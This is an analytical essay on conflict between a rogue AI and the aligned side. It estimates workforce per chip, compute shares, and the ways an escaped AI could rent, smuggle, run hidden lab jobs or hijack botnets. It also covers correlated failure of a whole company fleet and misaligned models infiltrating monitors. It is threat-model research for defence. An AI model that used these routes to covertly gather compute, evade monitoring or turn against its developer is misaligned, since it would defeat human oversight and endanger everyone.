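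Bargaining experiments have mixed results. Clarke and Sopher gave two players either 5 units each or 7 and 3, which they could put into a joint pot or into defence. If they couldn't agree on how to split the pot, a lottery weighted by their defence spending gave all of it to one of them. Most players spent too much on defence, but they compromised more often than predicted, even when fighting would have earned them more. Clarke and Sopher attribute this partly to generosity and partly to risk aversion, and an AI may have neither. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that conflict was more likely between unequal players when they made their own demands, but that inequality made no difference when the proposal came from outside.

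Bargaining models may not apply to a rogue side with 1% of compute. Goldstein excludes AI systems much weaker than humanity because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would have no reason to bargain. Mohseni warns that even a peaceful agreement could leave humans worse off than they were before AI, because bargaining only protects each side from doing worse than it would if talks failed.

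### How much compute the aligned side would use

A majority of the world's compute protects people only to the extent that someone uses it for defence. Suppose again that the aligned side holds 99% of compute and the rogue side puts its whole 1% into fighting. The ratio form gives the rogue side these chances of winning:

| Aligned compute used for defence | Rogue side's chance, m = 1 | Rogue side's chance, m = 2 |
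|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% |

The first few percent of compute spent on defence make the most difference. A society that used 1% of its AI for defence could greatly improve its chances by moving to 10%, while going from 50% to 100% would help little and stop all other work.

The aligned side may put too few units into fighting, even if everyone acts sensibly, because its members decide separately. In the worked example with m = 1, one owner of all 99 aligned units would use 9 of them to fight. Now suppose ten companies own equal parts, each decides separately, and a rogue victory would ruin all of them. Each company gives up every unit it uses for defence but gets only a tenth of the benefit. By the same calculation, the companies would use a total of about 2.6 units, and the rogue side's chance of winning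 would rise from 10% to 27%. A government could fix this by requiring every company to contribute, if it acted before the attack.

If monitoring is too weak, misaligned AI may be able to spread from any starting size. In Mohseni's model of competing AI variants, if aligned systems give up 20% of their resources to humans and monitors take everything from each misaligned system they catch, the monitors need to catch at least 20% of misaligned systems to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, misaligned ones may infiltrate them. If the detection rate starts at 50% and falls with infiltration, misaligned AI would take over once it made up more than 60% of the population.

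The rogue side probably couldn't use all its compute to fight either. It would have to stay hidden, copy itself to new machines, and perhaps earn money to rent servers. If that took half its compute, the aligned side would need only half as much to keep the same odds. The aligned side could also increase its effort during the conflict, since a data centre could be switched from answering customers' questions to searching for intruders within a day. But its owners would first have to know there were intruders, and until then the rogue side would face only the defences people had already chosen to pay for.

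## How many AI workers a share of compute buys, and how fast they think

The four views compare how much work two sides can do, but what the sides hold is chips. A stock of chips can run

N = C × s / w

A stock of compute can run C × s / w AI workers at once, where C is the number of chips in H100 equivalents (H100e), s is how many tokens each chip produces per second, and w is how many tokens per second a worker needs to keep pace with a person.

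### What a million chips can run

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A language model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter (an internal number it uses for that token). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and that chips serving customers reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed. With 150 billion active parameters and 7% of the rated speed, s is about 460 tokens per second per H100. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that in 2025 OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100e.

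The number of tokens a worker needs is less certain. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but an AI often needs more tokens to do the same work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. On tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which would be 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. A middle value of 2.5 million makes w about 87 tokens per second.

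One million H100e could then run about 5.3 million workers at once. Because they don't sleep, they would do as much work in 24 hours as 16 million people working eight hours each.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold. Ten times as many chips would do the work of 160 million people. With ten times as many active parameters, or ten times as many tokens per task, the same million chips would do the work of 1.6 million. The table varies each input across Epoch AI's range while holding the others fixed.

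| Input | Range | People's work done by one million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 300 billion to 50 billion | 8 to 48 million |
| Fraction of rated speed | 5% to 30% | 11 to 68 million |
| Tokens per workday | 8 million to 0.8 million | 5 to 50 million |
| All three together | Worst to best | 1.8 to 640 million |

Chips also produce fewer tokens per second when the model has to process longer inputs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 0.5 billion with 128,000. An agent working through a large codebase might therefore need forty times as much compute per token of output as a chatbot.

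Other estimates are much lower. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world total at 6.8 million workers, and Milkweed's *Compute as People* puts it at about 8 million. The 2026 paper assumes that a worker needs about 2.9 million tokens a day, which is close to the middle value above. But one of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI, so that method measures how much work people are buying rather than how much the chips could do. Another approach divides the chips' speed by a guess at the speed of the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, this approach would give about 240,000 workers for a million H100e.

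If both sides run the same model equally well, this uncertainty cancels out when we compare their workforces. It matters much more for an attack that needs a fixed amount of work. The earlier example needed 1,000 years of expert work in six months, or 2,000 experts working at once. That takes about 125 H100e at 16 people per chip, and about 1,100 at the bottom of the range. Even at the top of the range, a rogue AI of Kimi K2.6's size would need at least six H100s to fit into memory. All of this assumes that the AI can do the experts' work.

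### Copies against speed

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation, but one fetch can serve a batch of copies. Goedecke compares batching to a bus. If the bus left as soon as one person got on, that passenger wouldn't have to wait, but most of the seats would be empty.

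Epoch AI models an idealised rack of 72 chips running copies of Kimi K2.6. Each step produces one token per copy. Fetching the model's parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds per step, however many copies are running, and each copy adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. At 869 copies, each produces about 770 tokens per second. Cutting the number to ten would raise that to about 1,140, making each remaining copy about 50% faster, but the rack would lose 98% of its total output. Real racks are slower, partly because other delays add about 5 milliseconds to each step.

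In 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave a formula in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* A developer can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast, which reduces total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed would become 14,400 copies working at 125 times human speed.

AI 2027 made a more detailed forecast for chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027. It forecast that a thousand of them could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Measurements also show that total output falls when each copy runs faster. In one test from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each copy's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports a smaller loss for another model,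 Kimi K3, where raising the speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second cut the output from 6,083 to 2,027.

| Estimate | Each copy speeds up by | Number of copies falls by | Fall according to Steinhardt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, forecast | 30 times | 440 times | 164 times |
| SemiAnalysis, measured | 10 times | 300 times | 34 times |
| Morph, measured | 4 times | 12 times | 8 times |

Running models faster has therefore taken more compute than Steinhardt expected, especially near the limit of what a chip can do. Software can raise that limit. SemiAnalysis tested a program called TileRT that reached up to 500 tokens per second on an eight-chip server, but the server could run only one copy of the model at a time. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6, and that OpenAI had a coding model running at 1,000 tokens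 per second.

If an AI needs 87 tokens per second to keep up with a person on software tasks, 500 tokens per second is only about six times human speed, and 1,000 is about eleven times. Measured against human thinking, at about 8 tokens per second, the same speeds would be about 63 and 125 times human speed. Large models working on long tasks are slower. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets refreshed* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro normally runs at 78 tokens per second, and by the 87-token measure that is roughly human pace. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the systems with data could run it at 200 tokens per second on realistic long tasks.

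A rogue AI with a small share of compute can still think quickly. A single good server can run one copy about as fast as a million servers could. Extra compute mostly lets a side run more copies. This helps the larger side when the work divides up well, as in searching many computers for intruders. It helps less when each step depends on the last, as in responding to an attack already under way. But the aligned side can easily set aside some chips for fast copies of its own.

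### Copies against quality

A side can also spend more compute on each worker to make it better, by running a larger model or letting it think for longer. Suppose a worker costs c units of compute and has quality q(c), meaning how quickly it disables opponents. A side with C units can run C/c workers. Under the linear law, its fighting strength is

q(c) × C/c

and under the square law it is

q(c) × (C/c)²

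Doubling the compute per worker makes a side stronger under the linear law only if quality more than doubles, and under the square law only if it more than quadruples. For example, a side with 10,000 units of compute could run 10,000 workers that use one unit each, or 1,000 workers that use ten units each and are 20 times as good. Together, the 1,000 better workers would be twice as strong as the 10,000 under the linear law, but only a fifth as strong under the square law.

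This may underestimate good workers, because a better AI is probably also harder to trick or shut down. If each good worker took ten times as much effort to disable, the 1,000 good workers would be twice as strong as the other side even under the square law. Some tasks may also require a minimum level of quality. If a weaker model can't find a flaw in a well-protected system, running 10,000 copies of it won't help.

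A model's price per token is a poor guide to the cost of solving a problem with it. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as its Opus model but needs fewer tokens to solve the same problem, which cancels much of the difference. A rogue AI without enough chips to train a better model could still improve its work by thinking for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's argument that using 100 times more compute for thinking improves results as much as using 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Epoch AI replies that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

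### Why workers don't simply add up

These calculations assume that each extra worker adds its full strength. Some informal models go further and add up the workers' abilities. Elo ratings, which measure ability in chess, can't be added this way because each 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If they could, two players rated 1,500 would play like one rated 3,000, which is stronger than any human. Adding the odds would be more reasonable, and would make ten equal players worth 400 points more than one. Even this is optimistic for work that can't be divided, since ten weak players discussing a move may do no better than the best of them alone.

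Identical copies tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested services that could complete eight of their requests. Groups running on five different models all left some of this capacity unused. They did better when each agent received a different number in its input than when all nine received the same one. Adding a little randomness may therefore be an easy way for a side with many copies to keep them from all making the same choice.

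Larger problems appear when agents have to organise themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios and five models. In one set of scenarios, researchers shared a budget of computing time too small for all their jobs. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 whose members could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

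Adding agents made many of them passive. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the fraction of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which reduced the average number of active agents from 2.6 to 1.6. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the fraction fell from 82% to 25%, but slightly more agents were still active in the larger teams.

Better organisation fixed much of this. When the researchers added a leader and told it to put the most valuable jobs first, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not. In another set of scenarios, where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

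The agents in *Worse Together* were working for different people, much like an aligned side made up of many companies and governments. Copies of a rogue AI might all share a goal, which would remove one source of trouble. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found problems even in teams with a shared goal. The study asked either one agent or a manager with eight coders to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets with the patients provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

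Programs built by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

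Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test all of it, notice the harm or fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

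This experiment measured what the teams chose to do rather than how much they could do, so it doesn't show that large teams are weak. But it suggests that a large aligned workforce could overlook an intruder because every agent assumes that looking for intruders is another agent's job. Teams may also be better at attacking, since Srinivasan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which teams of AI agents exploited previously unknown security flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

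If a side's output grew only as the number of workers to the power of 0.7, an advantage of 99 to 1 in workers would shrink to about 25 to 1 in output. The aligned side could avoid this loss by dividing into 99 teams, each as large as the rogue side. But that works only for jobs the teams can do independently, such as searching different data centres, and not for a single decision such as whether to shut down a power grid.

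### Effective share

A formula for effective share can combine these differences in how much work each side gets from its chips. Let R and A be the rogue and aligned shares of compute. Let e be how much work the rogue side gets from each unit of compute, relative to the aligned side, and let m be the fraction of its compute that the aligned side spends checking its own AI systems. The rogue side's effective share is

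eR / (eR + (1 − m)A)

Better models and more efficient software can change e quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware and market forces explain some of that drop, so suppose a year's lead in models and software lets a side do three times as much with the same chips.

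Suppose a rogue AI has 1% of the world's compute and a year's lead, because it escaped from a company whose best model is well ahead of those most people use. Its effective share rises to about 2.9%. But it runs on scattered chips, which work less efficiently than closely linked ones. In one SemiAnalysis comparison, linking 72 chips in a rack raised the peak output of each chip from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second. If the rogue AI loses the same factor of three, e returns to about 1, and its effective share to about 1%.

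The aligned side's checking makes little further difference. AI 2027 assumes that companies use a monitoring model that costs a tenth as much to run as the model it watches and reads half of that model's inputs and outputs. This adds about 5% to the cost of running the AI. With m at 5%, the rogue side's effective share is 1.05%.

The type of chip can matter more than any of these corrections. Nvidia's GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, but SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that racks of them performed up to 55 times as well as H100s when each copy ran at 75 tokens per second. At that speed, a rogue side with old chips might get only a twentieth as much work from each H100e as an aligned side with new chips, so a 1% share of compute would do the work of about 0.05%.

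Even if the aligned side used half its compute for checking, a 1% rogue share would only rise to about 2%. But if a tenth of the aligned side's compute were running models that secretly planned to change sides, the rogue share would jump to about 11% when they did.

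## How much compute a rogue AI could hold

In the last example, about a tenth of the world's compute changed sides. OpenAI alone was using roughly that much at the end of 2025. An AI that escaped on its own and had to rent, buy or steal its chips would probably hold well under 1% of the world's compute.

### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100e were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, but expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is new.

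Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chipmakers will have sold about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026.

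Most of these chips belong to five companies, and most are in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If they agreed, these five companies and the US government could switch off most of the world's AI chips in an emergency.

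The use of compute is less concentrated than its ownership. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller AI companies, models that anyone can download, and other uses such as choosing what people see on social media.

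### What a rogue AI could rent, steal or buy

The table gives rough ranges for four kinds of holding, as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the end of 2025. Every range depends on at least one guess.

| Kind of holding | H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 460 to 46,000 | 0.003% to 0.3% |
| Unnoticed jobs inside an AI company | 170 to 1,700 | 0.001% to 0.01% |
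| Smuggled or privately held chips | 6,600 to 66,000 | 0.04% to 0.4% |
| Hijacked computers and consumer devices | 250 to 50,000 | 0.002% to 0.3% |

How much compute a rogue AI could rent depends on its income. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for each H100e in 2024, and rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so $2.50 is a reasonable round figure. At that price, one H100e costs about $22,000 a year. An AI could rent about 460 H100e with $10 million a year, and about 46,000 with $1 billion. Ransomware gangs worldwide collected roughly $1 billion in 2023, so one rogue AI would have to make as much as all of them did to reach the top of this range. Income is the weakest assumption, since nobody knows how much an AI could earn or steal before banks and police noticed.

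*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so large customers have already taken much of this supply.

An AI might also run a few jobs unnoticed on a developer's own computers. In its *Progress Report* (May 2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined attempt to shut it down. If such jobs used between 0.01% and 0.1% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, that would be about 170 to 1,700 H100e.

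Those percentages are guesses about how much a company would overlook. At $2.50 an hour, 1,700 H100e would cost about $37 million a year, or 0.2% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. An accountant might miss that, but chips were scarce in 2026, so a researcher who had been waiting weeks for them might notice.

Chip smuggling provides the best evidence about large illicit holdings. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e (90% confidence) by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of compute sold worldwide and roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred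 thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

A higher estimate, from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.4 million H100e, using Epoch AI's figure of about 945 H100e per megawatt for a recent mix of Nvidia chips. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the estimate dates from a year later, when the world's stock had more than doubled. Each estimate is therefore about 3% of the chips sold by its date.

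Single cases of suspected chip smuggling can also be large. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and the company denies smuggling any. In another case, Chinese companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

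A rogue AI would have to compete with ordinary buyers for such chips. If it obtained between 1% and 10% of what smugglers are thought to have moved by the end of 2025, it would have 6,600 to 66,000 H100e. Private owners other than the five large cloud companies legally hold about 5.8 million H100e, and 1% of that gives a similar upper limit of 58,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at about $25,000, so 66,000 of them would cost about $1.65 billion, not including servers, buildings or electricity. The weakest assumption is the fraction of the market that a rogue AI could capture, and even 1% may be too high.

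Hijacked machines are far more numerous but much less useful. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. The Conficker worm infected perhaps 10 million Windows computers around 2009, and Smominru, a botnet that secretly mined cryptocurrency, had about half a million in 2018. Suppose that one machine in ten has a gaming graphics card with a twentieth of an H100's rated speed. A botnet of Conficker's size would then have about 50,000 H100e, and one of Smominru's size would have about 2,500, or 250 if its machines were available only a tenth of the time. Epoch AI's world total does not include gaming cards.

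It is doubtful whether a capable AI could use this computing power at all. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while a gaming card might have a dozen, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. The AI might be limited to small models. Hijacked servers in data centres would be more useful, but their owners would also be more likely to notice. A thousand servers with eight H100s each would provide 8,000 H100e, and at $2.50 an hour for each H100e, their owners would be losing $480,000 worth of computing a day.

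The high ends of the four ranges add up to about 163,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's operating compute. Christiano's example of an unaligned AI with 1% of all resources is therefore close to the most an escaped AI could get by these means, unless the guesses are much too low. A more typical holding might be a tenth of that or less. The AI's share would also shrink unless it kept adding compute, because the world's stock more than doubles each year.

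### Could defenders keep it that small?

Some AI safety researchers expect defenders to shut rogue systems out of most of the chip supply, and doubt that such systems could ever hold 5% of it. A rogue AI that runs more workers leaves more traces. It might be able to raise money through crime, but defenders could more easily stop it from buying chips with the money than prevent the crimes. Governments and companies would probably handle new chips more carefully once they knew about the threat, so the rogue AI would fall further behind as its existing chips became outdated.

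Others think illicit holdings could be hard to limit. Nobody tracks all the chips already in private hands, and some countries would probably enforce the rules loosely. Police and armies have also found it very difficult to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups completely, even when they spent a great deal. These points are better evidence that a rogue AI would survive than that it would become large, since they are all consistent with it being stuck at 0.1% of compute.

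The history of chip smuggling partly supports each side. Hundreds of thousands of chips reached China despite the US government's efforts to keep them out. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear business use for, and the sellers supplied them anyway. But Nanos and colleagues report that the supply changed quickly after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and two server makers told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. A few companies can evidently cut off the supply of new chips within weeks once they decide to, but they would find it harder to recover chips they have already delivered.

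Large holdings also need a lot of electricity. Grunewald mentions a firm in Bangkok that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. By Epoch AI's conversion, 10,000 H100e need about 11 megawatts, roughly what 8,000 average American homes use. Investigators who knew what to look for could check power companies' records for customers using this much electricity, but they would have trouble telling a holding of 100 H100e from an ordinary business.

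The smugglers' chips went to a country whose government had little reason to enforce American export rules, an advantage a rogue AI might lack. If every major government were hunting for the AI, it probably couldn't get 3% of the world's chips. The smuggling figures would be a better guide to how much compute it could hold if one government protected it, perhaps because officials believed they could control it. So the disagreement depends more on whether the AI could find a powerful protector than on its skill at acquiring chips.

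For people who think a tiny share of compute is enough, even the low estimates are worrying. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the six-month attack described earlier would cost $1.4 million to $12 million. Keeping a rogue AI below 0.1% of world compute, or 16,000 H100e, would not prevent such an attack.

### When a whole fleet turns

An AI company's chips are already installed, powered and running its models. If those models turned against the company, they wouldn't have to acquire hardware first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column is again based on an assumed world total of 16 million H100e.

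| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

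The smallest of these fleets is nearly four times as large as the high-end total for renting, smuggling and theft. If only 12 million H100e were operating, OpenAI's share would be 15%.

All copies of a model have the same parameters, so if one copy would betray its developer under certain circumstances, the others probably would too. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together for the same reason. Human organisations rarely face anything similar, because 10,000 employees are unlikely to all become disloyal on the same day. With copies of an AI, the rogue share can rise from practically zero to 11% within hours.

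The weakest assumption is that every copy goes rogue and that together they gain control of all the developer's compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and training. If only the copies serving customers went rogue, they would have about 5% of the world's compute. Developers also run several models at once, and an older one might not have the same flaw. The copies would also be working on different tasks, and some might never encounter the circumstances that made others go rogue.

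The fleet figures could also be too low. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips outside OpenAI's own fleet, which may increase the compute running those models by as much as a quarter. Including those chips would raise the total to about 2.2 million H100e, or 14% of the world's compute. A popular model that anyone can download would be even harder to shut down, because its copies run on machines belonging to thousands of owners and no single company controls them all.

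Cloud companies own nearly all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which is a useful safeguard. If either developer lost control of its systems, the owner of the data centre could still cut the power. If the owners switched off 90% of OpenAI's fleet before the AI could stop them, the remaining 174,000 H100e would be a little over 1% of the compute still running. That is about as much as an escaped AI could get from all other methods combined, at their most successful, though the owners would at least know where these chips were. Switching off the fleet would also be expensive, because hundreds of millions of people and many businesses rely on it, and executives who weren't sure anything was wrong might hesitate for too long.

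An unlikely fleet failure can matter more than a likely theft because a fleet is so much larger than a stolen holding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an escaped AI gets 0.1% of the world's compute, and a 1% chance that OpenAI's whole fleet goes rogue. The escape adds 0.05 percentage points to the expected rogue share, and the fleet failure adds 0.11. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the escape would matter more only if fleet failure were less than half as likely as assumed here.

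The difference is greater if the larger side wins by more than its share. Under Lanchester's linear law, a rogue side with 0.1% of the compute needs workers 999 times as effective as its opponent's to be evenly matched. With 11%, it needs workers about eight times as effective. The square law raises the first figure to about a million and the second to about 65. A model from a leading developer might well be several times as effective as the models most defenders use, but it is hard to imagine one that is a million times as effective.

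A fault could also affect more than one developer. If all five used the same flawed training method and their models went rogue together, the rogue side would have about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of operating compute. If only 12 million H100e were operating, its share would be 51%. A joint failure is much less likely than a failure at one company, since the models would have to share a fault and act at about the same time. But it is the only case here in which the aligned side might start without a majority, and so without the guarantee that Taylor's theorem gives the larger coalition.

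The largest fleets are growing faster than the world's total stock, which makes correlated failure more dangerous each year. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI expected both companies' computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. If it did, and operating compute worldwide grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI's share would be about 17% at the end of the year and Anthropic's about 11%. Epoch AI also gives a deliberately simple projection in which two companies that start with a fifth of the world's compute, and grow a third faster than the total, have about 80% of it within five years. If they split that equally, a fault in one company's models could put 40% of the world's compute on the rogue side without any theft of chips.

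## What attackers and defenders spend in computer security

To steal chips, or to keep control of a fleet after turning on its developer, a rogue AI would have to get past computer security professionals. Companies and criminals have spent money against each other for decades, so their budgets might show how much defenders need to spend for each dollar an attacker spends. An aligned side with 99% of the world's compute could sustain a ratio of up to 99 to 1.

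### Who pays when security fails

The security engineer Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when an American bank customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, so a bigger budget doesn't always buy better protection.

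Anderson, in *The Threat*, describes a general problem in which one person guards a system and another bears the loss when it fails. The economist Hal Varian noticed it in attacks that flood a website with traffic from hijacked computers. People might spend $100 to protect their own computer from viruses, but they wouldn't spend $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. A rogue AI running on somebody's gaming card might cost the owner little more than electricity, so the owner would have little reason to pay for its removal. Varian suggested charging the operators of the networks where the attacks originated, because they could press their customers to install protection.

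Governments can have mixed motives too. In another of Anderson's examples, an American intelligence agency finds a flaw in Windows. It can report the flaw and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and be able to spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan. Compute that a government uses to find flaws therefore helps defend the aligned side only if the government lets someone fix them.

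### How much a company should spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on security if it cares only about its own money. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing, and S(z, v) the chance after it spends z. The net benefit of spending z is

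[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function, which are formulas for how spending reduces the chance of a breach:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α > 0 and β ≥ 1 describe how well the spending works. For both classes, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the expected loss without any protection.

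Suppose an attack is certain and has a 40% chance of causing a breach, which would cost $10 million. With no spending on security, the expected loss is $4 million. If α and β are both 1 in the first formula and z is in millions of dollars, spending $1 million halves the chance of a breach to 20%. The expected loss falls to $2 million, for a total cost of $3 million. Spending $2 million would reduce the chance to about 13% but raise the total cost to $3.3 million. The best budget is $1 million, a quarter of the original expected loss. If a breach would cost $1 billion instead, the best budget would be $19 million, less than 5% of the expected loss without spending.

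The 37% limit doesn't hold for every breach function. Jan Willemson (2006) found one that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but makes it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing the conditions slightly, Willemson brought the figure close to 100%. For example, suppose risk falls in a straight line as a company spends more, reaching zero at $3.9 million. If the company's expected loss is $4 million, it saves slightly more than a dollar for every dollar it spends, so it should spend the full $3.9 million. Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012) proved that the limit holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the previous dollar or a smaller one.

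Even where the rule holds, defenders can't use it to work out how much compute they need, because it compares spending with the company's own losses and ignores the attacker's budget. The original model also leaves out losses to other people, which Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added in a 2015 extension. If the $10 million breach also cost outsiders $80 million, the best budget for everyone together would be $5 million, but the company would still spend only $1 million. If a rogue AI captured a data centre and used it to attack the world, nearly all of the loss would fall on outsiders.

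### Security budgets and criminal income

Several published figures allow a direct comparison between defenders and attackers. The results vary enormously.

| What is compared | Defenders | Attackers or losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam prevention and spammers' income, 2010 | $1 billion | $8 million | 120 to 1 |
| All security spending and ransomware payments, 2024 | $193 billion | $0.8 billion | 240 to 1 |
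| All security spending and a broad estimate of criminal revenue, 2018 | $114 billion | $1,500 billion | 1 to 13 |
| All security spending and losses from cybercrime, 2020 | $145 billion | $945 billion | 1 to 6.5 |
| Security staff and members of known hacking groups, 2024 | 5.5 million | 75,000 | 73 to 1 |

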